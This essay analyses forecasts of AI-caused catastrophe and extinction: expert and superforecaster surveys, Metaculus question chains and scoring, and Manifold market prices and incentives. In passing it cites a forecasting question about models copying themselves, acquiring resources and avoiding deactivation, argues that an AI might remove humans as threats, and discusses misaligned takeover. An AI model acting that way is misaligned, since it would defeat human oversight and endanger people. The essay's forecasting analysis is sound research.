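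A forecaster might put the probability of the catastrophe at 20%, the probability of the crux at 35%, and the probability of the catastrophe if the crux happens at 28%. The first formula then gives a 15.7% probability of the catastrophe if the crux doesn't happen. With base-10 logarithms, the crux scores 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will occur would earn the maximum score of 0.217. The crux scores about 2% of that maximum, which makes it a good question by the study's standards.

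Each group would learn most from finding out whether people like themselves had changed their minds. For concerned participants, the best question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.) For sceptics, it was whether the median XPT superforecaster would, in 2030, put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The median sceptic would learn nothing from the question about alignment researchers.

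Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is simple deference. When people whose judgment you trust change their minds, they have probably seen something that would convince you too, which you can't assume of people whose reasoning you already think is faulty. Several topics that dominate public debate also scored zero for the median person in both groups, including whether the American economy would average 4% growth until 2030 and whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before release.

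### Why the best crux closes so little of the gap

One question stood out for bringing the two sides together. It asks whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can find ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". To measure how far a question narrows a disagreement, the institute took all 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The middle pair for this question was Blake and Yael (both pseudonyms):

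| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, current forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that they find them | 15% | 31.5% | |

The institute used the geometric mean of odds to combine the two probabilities in the last row into 22.17%. Weighting the two possible gaps by that figure gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, 1.0 less than the original 22.7. Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.48 points, a narrowing of 1.2, evidently because they measured the reduction on a logarithmic scale, got 5.35%, and applied that percentage to the original gap.

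Either way the effect is small, and the reason is partly mathematical. Yael can't expect the answer to push her in a particular direction. If she could, she should already have moved. Her two conditional forecasts, weighted by her own 31.5%, average out to the 22.9% she started with. The gap shrinks in expectation only because Blake thinks the finding is less likely than she does, which pulls the combined chance below hers. The narrowing is therefore roughly

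(31.5% − 22.17%) × (30.5 − 19.4) ≈ 1.0 percentage point,

and Blake's own updates contribute almost nothing.

A question can close most of the gap between two people's forecasts only if they disagree sharply about its answer and agree that the risk depends almost entirely on that answer. The study gives an invented example in which one person puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 1% and another at 40%, but both would say about 90% if AI transformed the economy by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about whether that transformation will happen, so their forecasts would nearly match in 2030. None of the study's real questions came close to this.

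The sceptics' low starting forecasts also limit how likely they can think they are to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to ever raising that forecast to 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already averages out to 0.1%. The median sceptic would rise to 1% if testers found the dangerous abilities, but gave that only a 1% chance. Most of the expected convergence therefore comes from years without such a finding, after which the median concerned participant would fall from 25% to about 23%.

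All of this concerns averages. If the testers did report these abilities, the medians would be 25% and 1%. The groups would be hardly any closer in percentage points, but the ratio between their medians would fall from 250 to 25.

The answers to some questions would push the groups further apart. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Ten of the 22 participants said such growth would make them more worried, eight said less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Very fast growth could mean that people had learned to control powerful AI, or that dangerous AI was close.

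These conditional forecasts are also shaky. One question was about AI killing large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. Concerned participants' median forecast if this happened was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour. The second figure was lower than their forecast without any such events. They also expected most policy changes to matter little, but several later revised their forecasts because of policy news.

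### What changes over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a much longer period. The set included human extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10. The medians were:

| One of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
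| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies a total risk of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. (The sceptics' column adds up to more than 100% because each figure is a separate median.) The concerned group expected almost all of the risk to fall before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole millennium.

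Rosenberg and colleagues emphasize the longer timescale, but the wider definition did at least as much to reduce the ratio between the groups' forecasts. With the deadline kept at 2100, replacing "existential catastrophe" with the wider set of outcomes lowers the ratio from about 170 to less than 5. Extending the deadline to 3023 then lowers it to 1.3. In percentage points, however, the wider definition increases the gap from 20 to 27, and the longer period then reduces it to 10. The two groups therefore nearly agree, but on a different question from the one that divided forecasters in the XPT.

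Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. But when asked for the year by which AI would have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450, and three sceptics said never.

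Those two answers from the sceptics look hard to reconcile, so the institute called some of the sceptics to ask about them. They thought the last few per cent of tasks might matter most, as with cars that can mostly drive themselves but still need a driver. They expected robots to lag behind software. They also thought people might build powerful AI but choose not to use it widely, because of its cost or by collective decision. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance by 2100, against 4% in the concerned group.

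The two groups disagreed even more about what AI systems would try to do. For extinction by 2100 through people deliberately misusing AI, the concerned participants' median was 0.5% and the sceptics' was 0.03%, a ratio of 17. For extinction that an AI brings about intentionally, the medians were 12% and 0.02%, a ratio of 600. The concerned participants argued that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to gather resources and remove threats, including humans. The sceptics accepted that this was possible but saw no good reason to think it likely, and they pointed out that violence and deception have drawbacks for those who use them.

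As in the XPT, the difficulty of killing the last survivors explains less of the disagreement. When the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were still 32% and 1%.

### Who has to prove what

Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics argued that humanity has lasted hundreds of thousands of years and the world usually changes slowly, so a prediction of humanity's end this century needs strong evidence. The concerned participants pointed out that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. They thought the extraordinary claim was that people would go on living safely beside something much more intelligent.

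If extinction requires five independent things to go wrong, each with a 30% chance, the risk is 0.24%. If survival instead requires five independent things to go right, each with a 90% chance, the risk is 41%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, and most of the difference comes from choosing which outcome requires five things to happen.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the argument at the top of the concerned group's list, that survival needs many things to go right, was missing from the sceptics' version of that list. This is the only clear sign in the survey that the sceptics hadn't fully absorbed the other side's case.

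The institute found that concerned participants put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Another reader thought this might have nothing to do with temperament, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory. A third replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the excuse for them, and that an argument that doesn't persuade people with excellent forecasting records is probably not good enough. This reader added that AI safety researchers have more reason to be biased, because they would be among the most important people in history if they were right.

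The reply has some merit, but it relies on the sceptics' judgement as if they were neutral. The institute selected them for their low forecasts, so they were always likely to be hard to persuade. Their forecasting records also come mostly from questions that resolve within two years.

Differences in values seem to play a small part. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an automated analysis of arguments about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, covered quite different people and also found that they disagreed mainly about causes and predictions, not morals.

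### Better questions, judged by eight people

Forecasting platforms may be asking the wrong questions, since people learn so little about extinction from the popular ones. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to produce better questions by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named an event, usually by 2030, that was at least 10% likely and would change that probability substantially, and estimated the change. Next, they did the same for a second event, assuming the first had happened, and so on towards 2100. The answers can be drawn as a branching tree.

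The staff turned these events into 75 questions with precise rules for resolving them. Eight superforecasters judged each question in about a minute. In a follow-up survey, the same eight spent about 20 minutes on each of the most promising questions, plus a few chosen for variety. The institute calculated the value of information as in the debate study, as a share of the most each person could learn, and averaged the results. For comparison, the eight also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market.

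Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven but wasn't statistically significant. The most informative interview question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and the response being ineffective, reached 6.3% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the most informative popular question.

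The "nine times as informative" figure is based on eight people's estimates of how they would react to the answers. All eight had just taken part in the debate study and put the probability of AI extinction below 1%. They had also helped choose which interview questions reached the final survey, which gave those questions an advantage over the popular ones. Metaculus and Manifold users had not written their questions to shed light on extinction. The averages can depend heavily on one rater's high score, and for every question, at least one rater thought the answer would tell them little or nothing.

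Eleven concerned experts rated some of the same questions as the superforecasters. Of the questions for 2030, the one both groups ranked first was whether AI systems will block a substantial number of people from their money, from voting, from moving freely or from other basic parts of life. A Yes would multiply the superforecasters' average forecast of extinction, 0.25%, by about 13 and roughly double the experts' average of 17%. The experts' forecast would then be about ten times the superforecasters', down from nearly 70 times.

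McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the study can't show whether better forecasters would have given different answers. Every participant in the surveys was either a sceptical superforecaster or a concerned expert, so any difference between the groups could come from forecasting skill, professional training or prior views on AI.

### Skilled forecasters with a high number

Samotsvety is an exception to the usual pattern of skilled forecasters giving low estimates. It is a small group of forecasters with strong records on prediction platforms, and it has also published forecasts about nuclear war. Thirteen of its members gave a combined 25% chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100. The XPT's superforecasters, also chosen for their records, gave 2.13% for an AI catastrophe and 0.38% for AI extinction.

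These figures describe different outcomes. In a misaligned takeover, AI systems whose goals conflict with ours take control, which could happen without anyone dying. Samotsvety's estimate also excluded extinction through human misuse of AI, which the XPT included. It was also conditional on no catastrophe occurring before the arrival of "APS" systems. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith uses this term for AI that has advanced abilities, makes plans and understands how power works. Even if there were a 9% chance of an earlier catastrophe, removing this condition would only lower the estimate from 25% to about 23%.

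For the difference in outcome to account for the whole gap, Samotsvety's members would have to agree with the XPT superforecasters about both extinction and catastrophe. If AI can cause extinction only by taking over, agreeing about extinction means believing that only about 1.5% of takeovers end in extinction by 2100 (0.38% divided by 25%). Agreeing about catastrophe means believing that more than nine in ten takeovers kill less than a tenth of humanity in any five-year period. Someone could hold that view, but they would need a lot of confidence that a hostile AI would show restraint.

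If a tenth of takeovers ended in extinction, Samotsvety's forecast would imply a 2.5% risk of extinction, about seven times the superforecasters' figure and close to the 3% that the XPT's AI experts gave. If half did, it would imply 12.5%. The difference between forecasting takeover and forecasting extinction could therefore easily explain most of the gap, but probably not all of it, so the two groups of good forecasters probably also disagree about the risk itself.

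It is hard to say which group deserves more weight. The XPT had many more superforecasters and used reciprocal scoring. Samotsvety's members may have thought about AI for longer and understood it better, though this is a guess. Thirteen people who choose to forecast together are likely to share information and assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 13 strangers would be.

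### How much recruitment explains

One simple explanation attributes nearly all of the disagreement to who becomes an expert. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* suggests that people who are too pessimistic about catastrophes in general are more likely to study them, and so become the experts whom surveys later consult. Superforecasters who are too pessimistic or too optimistic find out when their forecasts resolve, but experts may never get that correction.

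In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that, among 111 AI experts, the least worried were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety, which would fit this explanation. When asked on a five-point scale whether people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. But the survey included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, and only a tenth of the people Field contacted replied.

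Field takes the result as a reason to explain the basic concepts better, but it could equally mean that worried people read more about AI safety. The debate study offers a partial test, because its sceptics did learn the concepts. They could restate most of the arguments for worrying but hardly changed their forecasts, so for them, at least, unfamiliarity didn't explain their scepticism.

Recruitment clearly determines the size of a published gap. The debate study would have started with a much smaller gap if the institute had set its cut-offs at 5% and 6% instead of 1% and 10%. But recruitment doesn't explain why two people who have heard the same arguments draw opposite conclusions, and it can't show which of them is wrong.

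## Metaculus: high on catastrophe, low on extinction

Metaculus doesn't recruit its forecasters, so each forecast comes from whoever chose to answer the question. By November 2025, about 1,700 people had answered *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017), written by the user jzima, and their Community Prediction was 1%. By late October 2025, only 413 had answered *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018), written by the user Tamay, and their Community Prediction was 35%. That question covers a fall within any five-year period. Together, these figures imply that about one catastrophe in 35 would end in extinction. The same calculation for the XPT's superforecasters gives one in nine.

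Metaculus's threshold for a catastrophe is, if anything, slightly harder to reach than the XPT's, so the wording of the question doesn't explain why the forecast is so high. Metaculus counts a net fall in population, and the world currently adds about 4% every five years, so a disaster that killed exactly a tenth of humanity over five years might not count.

Metaculus users forecast a higher risk of catastrophe than the XPT's participants mainly because they are more worried about disasters that don't involve AI. They attribute about a quarter of the risk to AI, which leaves roughly a 26% chance of catastrophe from war, disease and everything else. Subtracting the XPT's medians for AI from its medians for all causes leaves about 7% for superforecasters and 8% for experts. Medians don't subtract exactly, but the Metaculus forecast is more than three times either figure. For AI, the Metaculus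 forecasts imply a 9% chance of catastrophe, between the superforecasters' 2% and the AI experts' 12%.

### A catastrophe, its cause and its severity

Tamay also wrote a set of linked questions in 2018 to find out where the risk comes from. In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), named after the end of the world in Norse mythology, users first forecast whether a global catastrophe will happen by 2100. They then assume that one happens and forecast whether a particular cause, such as AI or nuclear war, will be responsible. Finally they assume a catastrophe from that cause and forecast whether it will cut the population by at least 95%. Multiplying the three answers for each cause, and adding up the causes, gives a probability of near-extinction:

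P(near-extinction) ≈ Σ P(catastrophe) × P(cause i | catastrophe) × P(at least 95% die | catastrophe from cause i).

A separate question covers what happens next. If the population falls below 400 million (5% of eight billion), will humanity die out within 20 years? For AI, the whole chain looks like this:

| Step | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Forecasters (latest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe happens by 2100 | 35% | 35% (October 2025) | 413 |
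| AI is the cause | 30% | 25% (June 2026) | 468 |
| At least 95% of people die | 26% | 30% (November 2025) | 309 |
| **Near-extinction through AI** | **2.7%** | **2.6%** | |
| Extinction follows | 22% | 22% (November 2025) | 44 |
| **Extinction through AI** | **0.60%** | **0.58%** | |

Metaculus users now expect AI to cause a smaller share of catastrophes. But their estimate of the chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people rose from 26% in October 2025 to 30% a month later, so the product of the two estimates hardly changes.

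The headline extinction question covers every cause, so the chain for AI alone isn't quite the right comparison. In July 2025, a commenter called skmmcj made the broader comparison in reply to *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?* (MichaelDickens, 2025), a post complaining that Metaculus' figures seemed to contradict one another. Metaculus' Community Prediction gave a 10% chance that a catastrophe from any cause, if one occurred, would kill at least 95% of people. Multiplying this by the 35% chance of a catastrophe gives a 3.5% chance of near-extinction. The extinction question then stood at 0.5%, so both forecasts could be right if one in seven of those near-extinction catastrophes killed everybody.

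With the extinction question now at 1%, the required proportion is 29%. This is close to users' direct forecasts on Metaculus' *Will extinction occur within 20 years of the human population falling below 400 million* (2021), which have been 22% and 29% at different times.

The two headlines therefore need not conflict, because someone can believe that a catastrophe is fairly likely, that it would rarely kill 95% of people, and that a few hundred million survivors would usually avoid extinction. Metaculus users also seem to expect the population to recover, though slowly. 28 forecasters gave a 75% chance that, if the population fell below 400 million and did not quickly go extinct, it would be back to five billion by 3000. For a deeper fall, the median answer to Metaculus' *If the human population declines to fewer than 100 million* (2020) was that getting back above one billion would take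 1,300 years.

The series also shows why AI matters much more for extinction than for catastrophe. Users gave an AI catastrophe a 30% chance of killing at least 95% of people, compared with 7% for a biological catastrophe and 5% (as of October 2024) for a nuclear one. Out of 100 catastrophes, AI would cause 25, and 7 or 8 of those would be near-extinctions. If the other 75 were about as survivable as nuclear and biological ones, they would add 4 or 5 more, for a total of 11 to 13. That is close to the 10 in 100 that users gave when they forecast severity for all causes at once.

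Splitting the question up helps with very small risks, because the product of several forecasts can fall below the 0.1% minimum for a single one. Tamay (2021), in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, used the series to estimate a 0.06% chance of near-extinction through nuclear war.

Adding the probabilities for each cause double-counts centuries in which two different disasters each nearly wipe out humanity. In *A Global Catastrophe This Century*, Tamay got 3.67% for near-extinction by treating the causes as mutually exclusive and 3.64% by treating them as independent. The correct total couldn't be lower than the 2.6% for AI alone, so overlap could have inflated the sum by at most about one percentage point, and Tamay thought the actual error was smaller.

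### Forecasts from different dates and different people

A bigger problem is that the numbers in the chain can come from different months. In September 2024, Metaculus users gave a 65% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one happened, would kill at least 95% of people, but by August 2025 the figure was 22%. Putting the 65% into the earlier column of the table and changing nothing else raises the probability of near-extinction through AI from 2.7% to 6.8% and of extinction from 0.6% to 1.5%. Combining a recent forecast for one step with an older one for another can therefore give a result that doesn't match what Metaculus users believed at any one time.

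The forecasters differ too. The extinction question has nearly 40 times as many forecasters as the question about what follows a fall below 400 million people. A reader of Tamay's 2021 post tried to estimate the risk from unknown causes by subtracting one Metaculus forecast from another. A commenter, alexrjl, advised against relying on the result because different users answer each question and their forecasts can be fairly inconsistent.

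Two newer questions show this inconsistency. The 76 forecasters who answered lbiii's *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (2024) gave a median of 2%, twice the probability that the larger crowd gave to extinction from any cause. The two answers don't strictly contradict each other, since a few thousand people might survive. But the table gives 2.6% for near-extinction through AI, which implies that about three-quarters of those disasters would leave fewer than 5000 people, while the chain has only 22% of them ending in extinction.

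will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024) also stood at 2%, with 142 forecasters in October 2025. Anyone who accepts that figure, and thinks AGI is nearly certain to arrive in the next few decades, should give extinction by 2100 a probability of almost 2% at least. People who seek out questions about AI may simply be more worried than the general crowd.

MichaelDickens's third example is a set of questions about how the existential risk from AGI depends on when it arrives. The answers range from 9.3% to 50%, which MichaelDickens calls definitely inconsistent with the extinction figure. That claim is too strong if users took "existential" in its usual sense, because a permanent loss of control to AI could leave billions of people alive. But for their forecasts to be consistent, users would still have to believe that the great majority of existential catastrophes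 from AGI don't kill everyone.

Users also disagree very widely within each question. In August 2025, the median on Tamay's catastrophe question was 35%, with a range of 10% to 60%. The median for AI as the cause was 30%, with a range of 10% to 66.6%. Multiplying the two medians gives AI a 10.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, but a user at the bottom of both ranges would give it 1%, and a user at the top of both would give it 40%.

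Finally, most forecasts of the later steps will probably never be scored. Metaculus annuls a conditional question if its condition turns out to be false, and then nobody receives a score. On the latest figures, there is about a 9% chance that an AI catastrophe will occur and allow the severity forecasts to be scored.

### Two ways of combining the same forecasts

MichaelDickens also calculated the probability of near-extinction from the Ragnarök series. It was 12.16% using the Community Prediction and 3.66% using the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to users with good records. The threefold difference appears to come only from how the site combined the same people's answers to the same questions.

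Some of that difference probably comes from old data. The 3.66% is the sum of the near-extinction figures in Tamay's 2021 post, which Tamay last updated in September 2023. The post's text still gives a total of about 1.9%, which fits the table from June 2022. Metaculus had stopped maintaining the Metaculus Prediction eight months before MichaelDickens wrote, so no current version existed.

The 12.16% figure also looks old. With a 35% chance of catastrophe, it requires about 35% of catastrophes to kill at least 95% of people. That share would be hard to reach with the August 2025 severities of 22% for AI, 23.9% for "other risks" and 1% for climate change, but much easier with an AI severity of 65%. skmmcj's 3.5% also came from community predictions, yet it is less than a third of 12.16%, so the choice of questions can evidently matter as much as the choice of average.

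A May 2021 exchange under Tamay's post gives a cleaner comparison, because both figures are for the same question. The Community Prediction for a global catastrophe by 2100 was then 24%. A commenter who worked with Metaculus, christianM, could see the weighted Metaculus Prediction and said it was lower, but above 14%. The community figure was therefore at most about 1.7 times the weighted one.

Small differences like this grow when probabilities are multiplied together. The Metaculus Prediction pushed forecasts further from 50%, which lowers any probability below 50%. Suppose, for illustration, that it did this by raising the odds to the power of 1.5. The table's earlier figures of 35%, 30% and 26% would become 28%, 22% and 17%, and their product would fall from 2.7% to 1.1%. Giving more weight to better forecasters could strengthen or weaken this effect, depending on their forecasts.

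Past accuracy gives almost no reason to prefer one aggregate over the other. On questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus Prediction's Brier score was 0.107, only 0.001 better than the Community Prediction's. Methods that perform almost identically on ordinary questions can still produce quite different estimates of near-extinction risk, because ordinary questions rarely involve multiplying several uncertain probabilities.

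### How Metaculus scores an 82-year question

The extinction question opened in November 2017 and closes in January 2100. Metaculus scores every moment of that period and takes the average. A forecast stands until the user changes or withdraws it, and the time before a user's first forecast counts as zero. For a yes-or-no question, the main score, called the Baseline score, works out as

Baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p),

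where p is the probability the user gave to what happened. Answering 50% earns nothing and certainty would earn 100.

Suppose three users joined in January 2026 and never changed their forecasts, which gave extinction a 10%, 1% and 0.1% chance. If humanity survives, they end up with about 76, 89 and 90 points respectively. If humanity died out tomorrow, their scores at that moment would be −232, −564 and −897, but no one would be alive to calculate them.

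Metaculus also calculates a Peer score, which compares each user with everyone else on the same question. These scores add up to zero, so a gain for one user lowers the scores of others.

When a question resolves early, Metaculus gives forecasters scores of zero for the remaining time, which prevents a kind of cheating. A question about whether someone will land on the Moon before 2030, for example, can resolve early only as Yes. Without the zeros, a user could exploit this by forecasting a high probability at first and a low one later. The rule works well for Moon landings, but it assumes that someone is still around to resolve the question after a Yes.

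Metaculus awards medals for accuracy by comparing questions of similar duration, so it can't award one for the extinction question until after 2100. But it awards medals for comments and for writing questions every year, based partly on how many people a question attracts. The author of a popular question about extinction can therefore win a medal decades before the people who forecast on it can win one for accuracy.

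Metaculus also has "spot" scores, which are based only on the forecasts standing at one chosen moment. For the extinction question, that moment was 13 November 2017, the day after the question opened. A spot score would therefore reward users for the accuracy of their earliest forecasts, regardless of how they revised them later.

### The incentive to forecast low

Metaculus users know that they can't lose points by forecasting a low probability of extinction. In a comment on the extinction question, one user recommended entering the lowest possible probability, and called the comment "pseudo humorous". Linch, replying to Tamay's post in February 2021, thought that some users took such comments seriously or were flippant about the question for other reasons. He advised readers to rely more on other sources.

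Pablo, another commenter, thought the strategy made little sense even for a selfish user. To enjoy the extra points, the user must still be alive in 2100 (Pablo guessed a 1% chance), Metaculus must still exist (6%), and the user must still care (15%). Multiplied together, these give a chance of roughly one in 10,000. Even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh such a small chance of a reward. Linch thought the chance of living until 2100 was somewhat higher, and another commenter found Pablo's original phrase, "virtually certain", a bit strong. Neither objection changes the answer much.

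Forecasters also have few points at stake. In the example above, someone who privately believed the probability was 10% would gain about 14 points by entering 0.1%, and someone who believed it was 1% would gain about one point.

Pablo's argument also means that users have little selfish reason to be careful. If nobody expects to collect points in 2100, an hour of research earns no more than a guess. Linch claimed that one of their comments had arguably moved the community's estimate by about 10%, which would be odd if most users had already thought hard about the question. But careless answers could be too high or too low, so carelessness doesn't explain why the extinction figure is low.

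Pablo conceded that the temptation might be real on questions with earlier deadlines, when users could expect to be alive at resolution. The question about extinction five years after AGI shows little sign of it. That question closes in 2036, well within most users' lifetimes, yet its 2% forecast is higher than the one for the whole century. The comparison is imperfect because different people answered the two questions, but widespread gaming should have lowered the forecast more on the one with the earlier deadline.

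The incentive does fit the overall pattern in one respect. Survivors of a catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity could still resolve questions and award points, so users would have no special reason to understate that risk. If they understated only the risk of extinction, the result would look like Metaculus' high forecast for catastrophe and low forecast for extinction.

But the other forecasts limit how much shading could explain. Even if every near-extinction went on to kill everyone, the 35% and the 10% would imply only a 3.5% chance of extinction, which would reduce the ratio between the headline forecasts from 35 to 10. That limit isn't firm, because a forecasting website might not survive the loss of 95% of people either, so users may have shaded their severity forecasts too.

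Selection could push in the opposite direction. Tamay suspected that the people most concerned about catastrophes are the most likely to forecast them and to keep their forecasts up to date. Recent forecasts get more weight, so a worried user who returns every month counts for more than an unworried one who answered once in 2018. The effect may be stronger on the catastrophe question, because the extinction question has four times as many forecasters and probably attracts more casual visitors. If so, part of the gap between 35% and 1% comes from who answered each question. Comparing the medians among users who answered both questions would show how much.

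## Prediction markets and bets on extinction

A forecaster can hold a forecast on Metaculus until 2100 without putting up any money, while a trader in a prediction market has to pay for a position on the first day and then wait. On Manifold, a market that runs on play money, the price for AI wiping out humanity by 2100 implies a 14% chance, seven times the closest Metaculus forecast. Incentives may explain that gap, although they push the price both up and down.

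### What a price normally measures

When a "yes" share costs 7 cents, a "no" share costs about 93 cents, because exactly one of the two will pay out $1. Traders who think 7% is too low buy "yes", and those who think it is too high buy "no". Each purchase moves the price towards the buyer's belief, so traders who profit from spotting an error also correct it.

A trader who buys a "yes" share on extinction for 7 cents loses the 7 cents if humanity survives and can't spend the $1 payout if it doesn't. The post *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* concludes that once traders notice this, market prices will systematically understate any risk that tends to kill the traders. A "no" share pays out in every future where its owner can use the money, so on this reasoning the "yes" price should fall to nearly zero, however likely traders think extinction is.

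The long wait works against that. At 4% interest, a dollar that arrives in 2100 is worth about 6 cents today:

$1 / 1.04^73.5 ≈ $0.056.

With "yes" at 14%, a "no" share costs 86 cents and pays $1 in 2100, a return of 0.2% a year. The same 86 cents in a savings account at 4% would grow to about $15. A trader who wants to match that return would therefore buy "no" only if it cost less than 6 cents, which means a "yes" price above 94%. When "yes" is below 94%, such traders have no reason to push its price down, even if they think extinction is nearly impossible.

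The problem shrinks as the deadline gets closer:

| Deadline | Value in June 2026 of $1 paid at the deadline | "Yes" price above which "no" beats saving at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2030 | 87 cents | 13% |
| Start of 2060 | 27 cents | 73% |
| Start of 2100 | 6 cents | 94% |

This table leaves out the trader's own opinion about extinction because that opinion shouldn't affect the choice between savings and a "no" share. Both are worthless to the trader if extinction happens. So the people who set the price are those who trade for fun, to express an opinion, or to resell their shares when the price moves.

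### Manifold's prices

On 12 June 2026, Dillard's *Manifold Creator* page showed the 14% market with 814 traders and a volume of 4.2 million mana. The page marks mana with a dollar sign, but traders can't cash it out. On the same day, Bills's *Manifold Creator* page showed 12% for the same outcome by 2060, with 209 traders and a volume of 283,000.

| Extinction caused by AI | By mid-century | By 2100 |
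|---|---|---|
| Manifold, June 2026 | 12% (2060) | 14% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | | 2% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 1.1% (2050) | 3% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.03% (2050) | 0.38% |

The Metaculus figure comes from lbiii's question, which counts any fall in the human population below 5,000. That condition should be slightly easier to meet than complete extinction, so the wording doesn't explain why Manifold's figure is higher. The lack of a reward for correctly betting "yes" doesn't explain it either, because that should make Manifold's figure lower than those on forums where nobody stakes anything.

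A better explanation is that these prices work like a survey. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* says such markets "trade more like opinion polls" because a "yes" bet can't win and a "no" bet earns less than other bets on the site. A commenter under Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* calls them "mana-weighted polls". If so, the 14% mostly reflects who finds the question interesting and how much mana they have.

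The prices for different deadlines fit this account, though they don't prove it. An earlier comparison, *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, found prices of 12% to 13% for deadlines of 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150, and inferred that traders expect little danger after 2060. Many worried people expect the danger early, as the concerned group in the 2023 debate study did. But traders may also have copied the price from one market to the next because correcting it would earn them so little.

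Contradictory prices can persist for the same reason. In a discussion under Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?*, a trader called jack noted that extinction from any cause was trading below extinction from AI alone. Suppose the prices were 4% and 6%. Buying "yes" on the first and "no" on the second would cost 98 cents and, in theory, guarantee at least a dollar. In practice, the trader collects only if humanity survives, and would then gain 2 cents after several years, which is less than a savings account would pay.

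Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks extinction from AI is highly likely, tried to fix the incentive problem with a market on extinction by 2030 that closes early. If humanity is still here in 2027, the market resolves "N/A" and Manifold returns the stakes. Until then, someone who bought "yes" before the price rose can sell and use the gain in other markets. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* recorded this market at 13%, when Martin Randall's ordinary market on the same outcome was at 5%.

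The 8-point difference could measure how much the usual incentives depress the price. It could also mean that people who share Yudkowsky's views are more likely to find his market, as the comparison suggests. Because of the early closing, traders profit by predicting what other traders will think before 2027, much as reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting other people's forecasts.

Markets on smaller disasters avoid part of this problem because survivors can collect their winnings. Scrooge McDuck set up a series on AI disasters of increasing size, hoping that people could extrapolate from the prices to estimate the probability of the largest ones. Few people traded, and at one point the series implied a 56% chance of an AI disaster killing at least 10,000 people before 2029 but only a 55% chance of one killing at least 1,000, which is impossible.

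Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* comes closer to covering a global catastrophe, and it stood at 5% with only seven traders. LEAP's experts gave 0.3% to an AI-related catastrophe by 2030, though their threshold was twice as many deaths, over five years instead of Manifold's three months. Yudkowsky commented that in most futures where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone, so the market covers a narrow case in which half a billion people die and Manifold still pays out.

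### Loans and interest on stakes

Traders can't deposit play money such as mana in a savings account, so they give up no interest by betting it on extinction. But a good trader can still earn more by betting on next month's election than by holding "no" for 74 years.

Manifold has tried to reduce this cost with loans. Under its *New financial system* (2026), traders can borrow up to their entire net worth, but no more than 5% of it on any one market. The loans cost 0.03% a day, or about 11% a year, so traders who borrowed to earn 0.2% a year on "no" would steadily lose money.

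Paying interest on stakes works better than offering loans. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* argues that loans never cover the whole cost of a bet, whereas interest can fully compensate bettors for the wait, so a fair bet stays fair. *Margin loans are good, and complement interest payments* (2026) largely agrees, but argues that skilled traders expect returns above any ordinary interest rate, so some of the distortion would remain.

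The two big real-money exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, now pay interest. Kalshi pays 3.25% on all positions and cash, according to Quantcha's *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket's Long-Term Problem*, a blog post from a trading-software company. Polymarket pays 4% on certain markets, with the stated aim of keeping long-term prices accurate, but can change the rate at any time. Economist Writing Every Day's *Long-Run Prediction Markets Just Got More Accurate* calls Kalshi's decision a big deal, which is probably true for most long-range questions.

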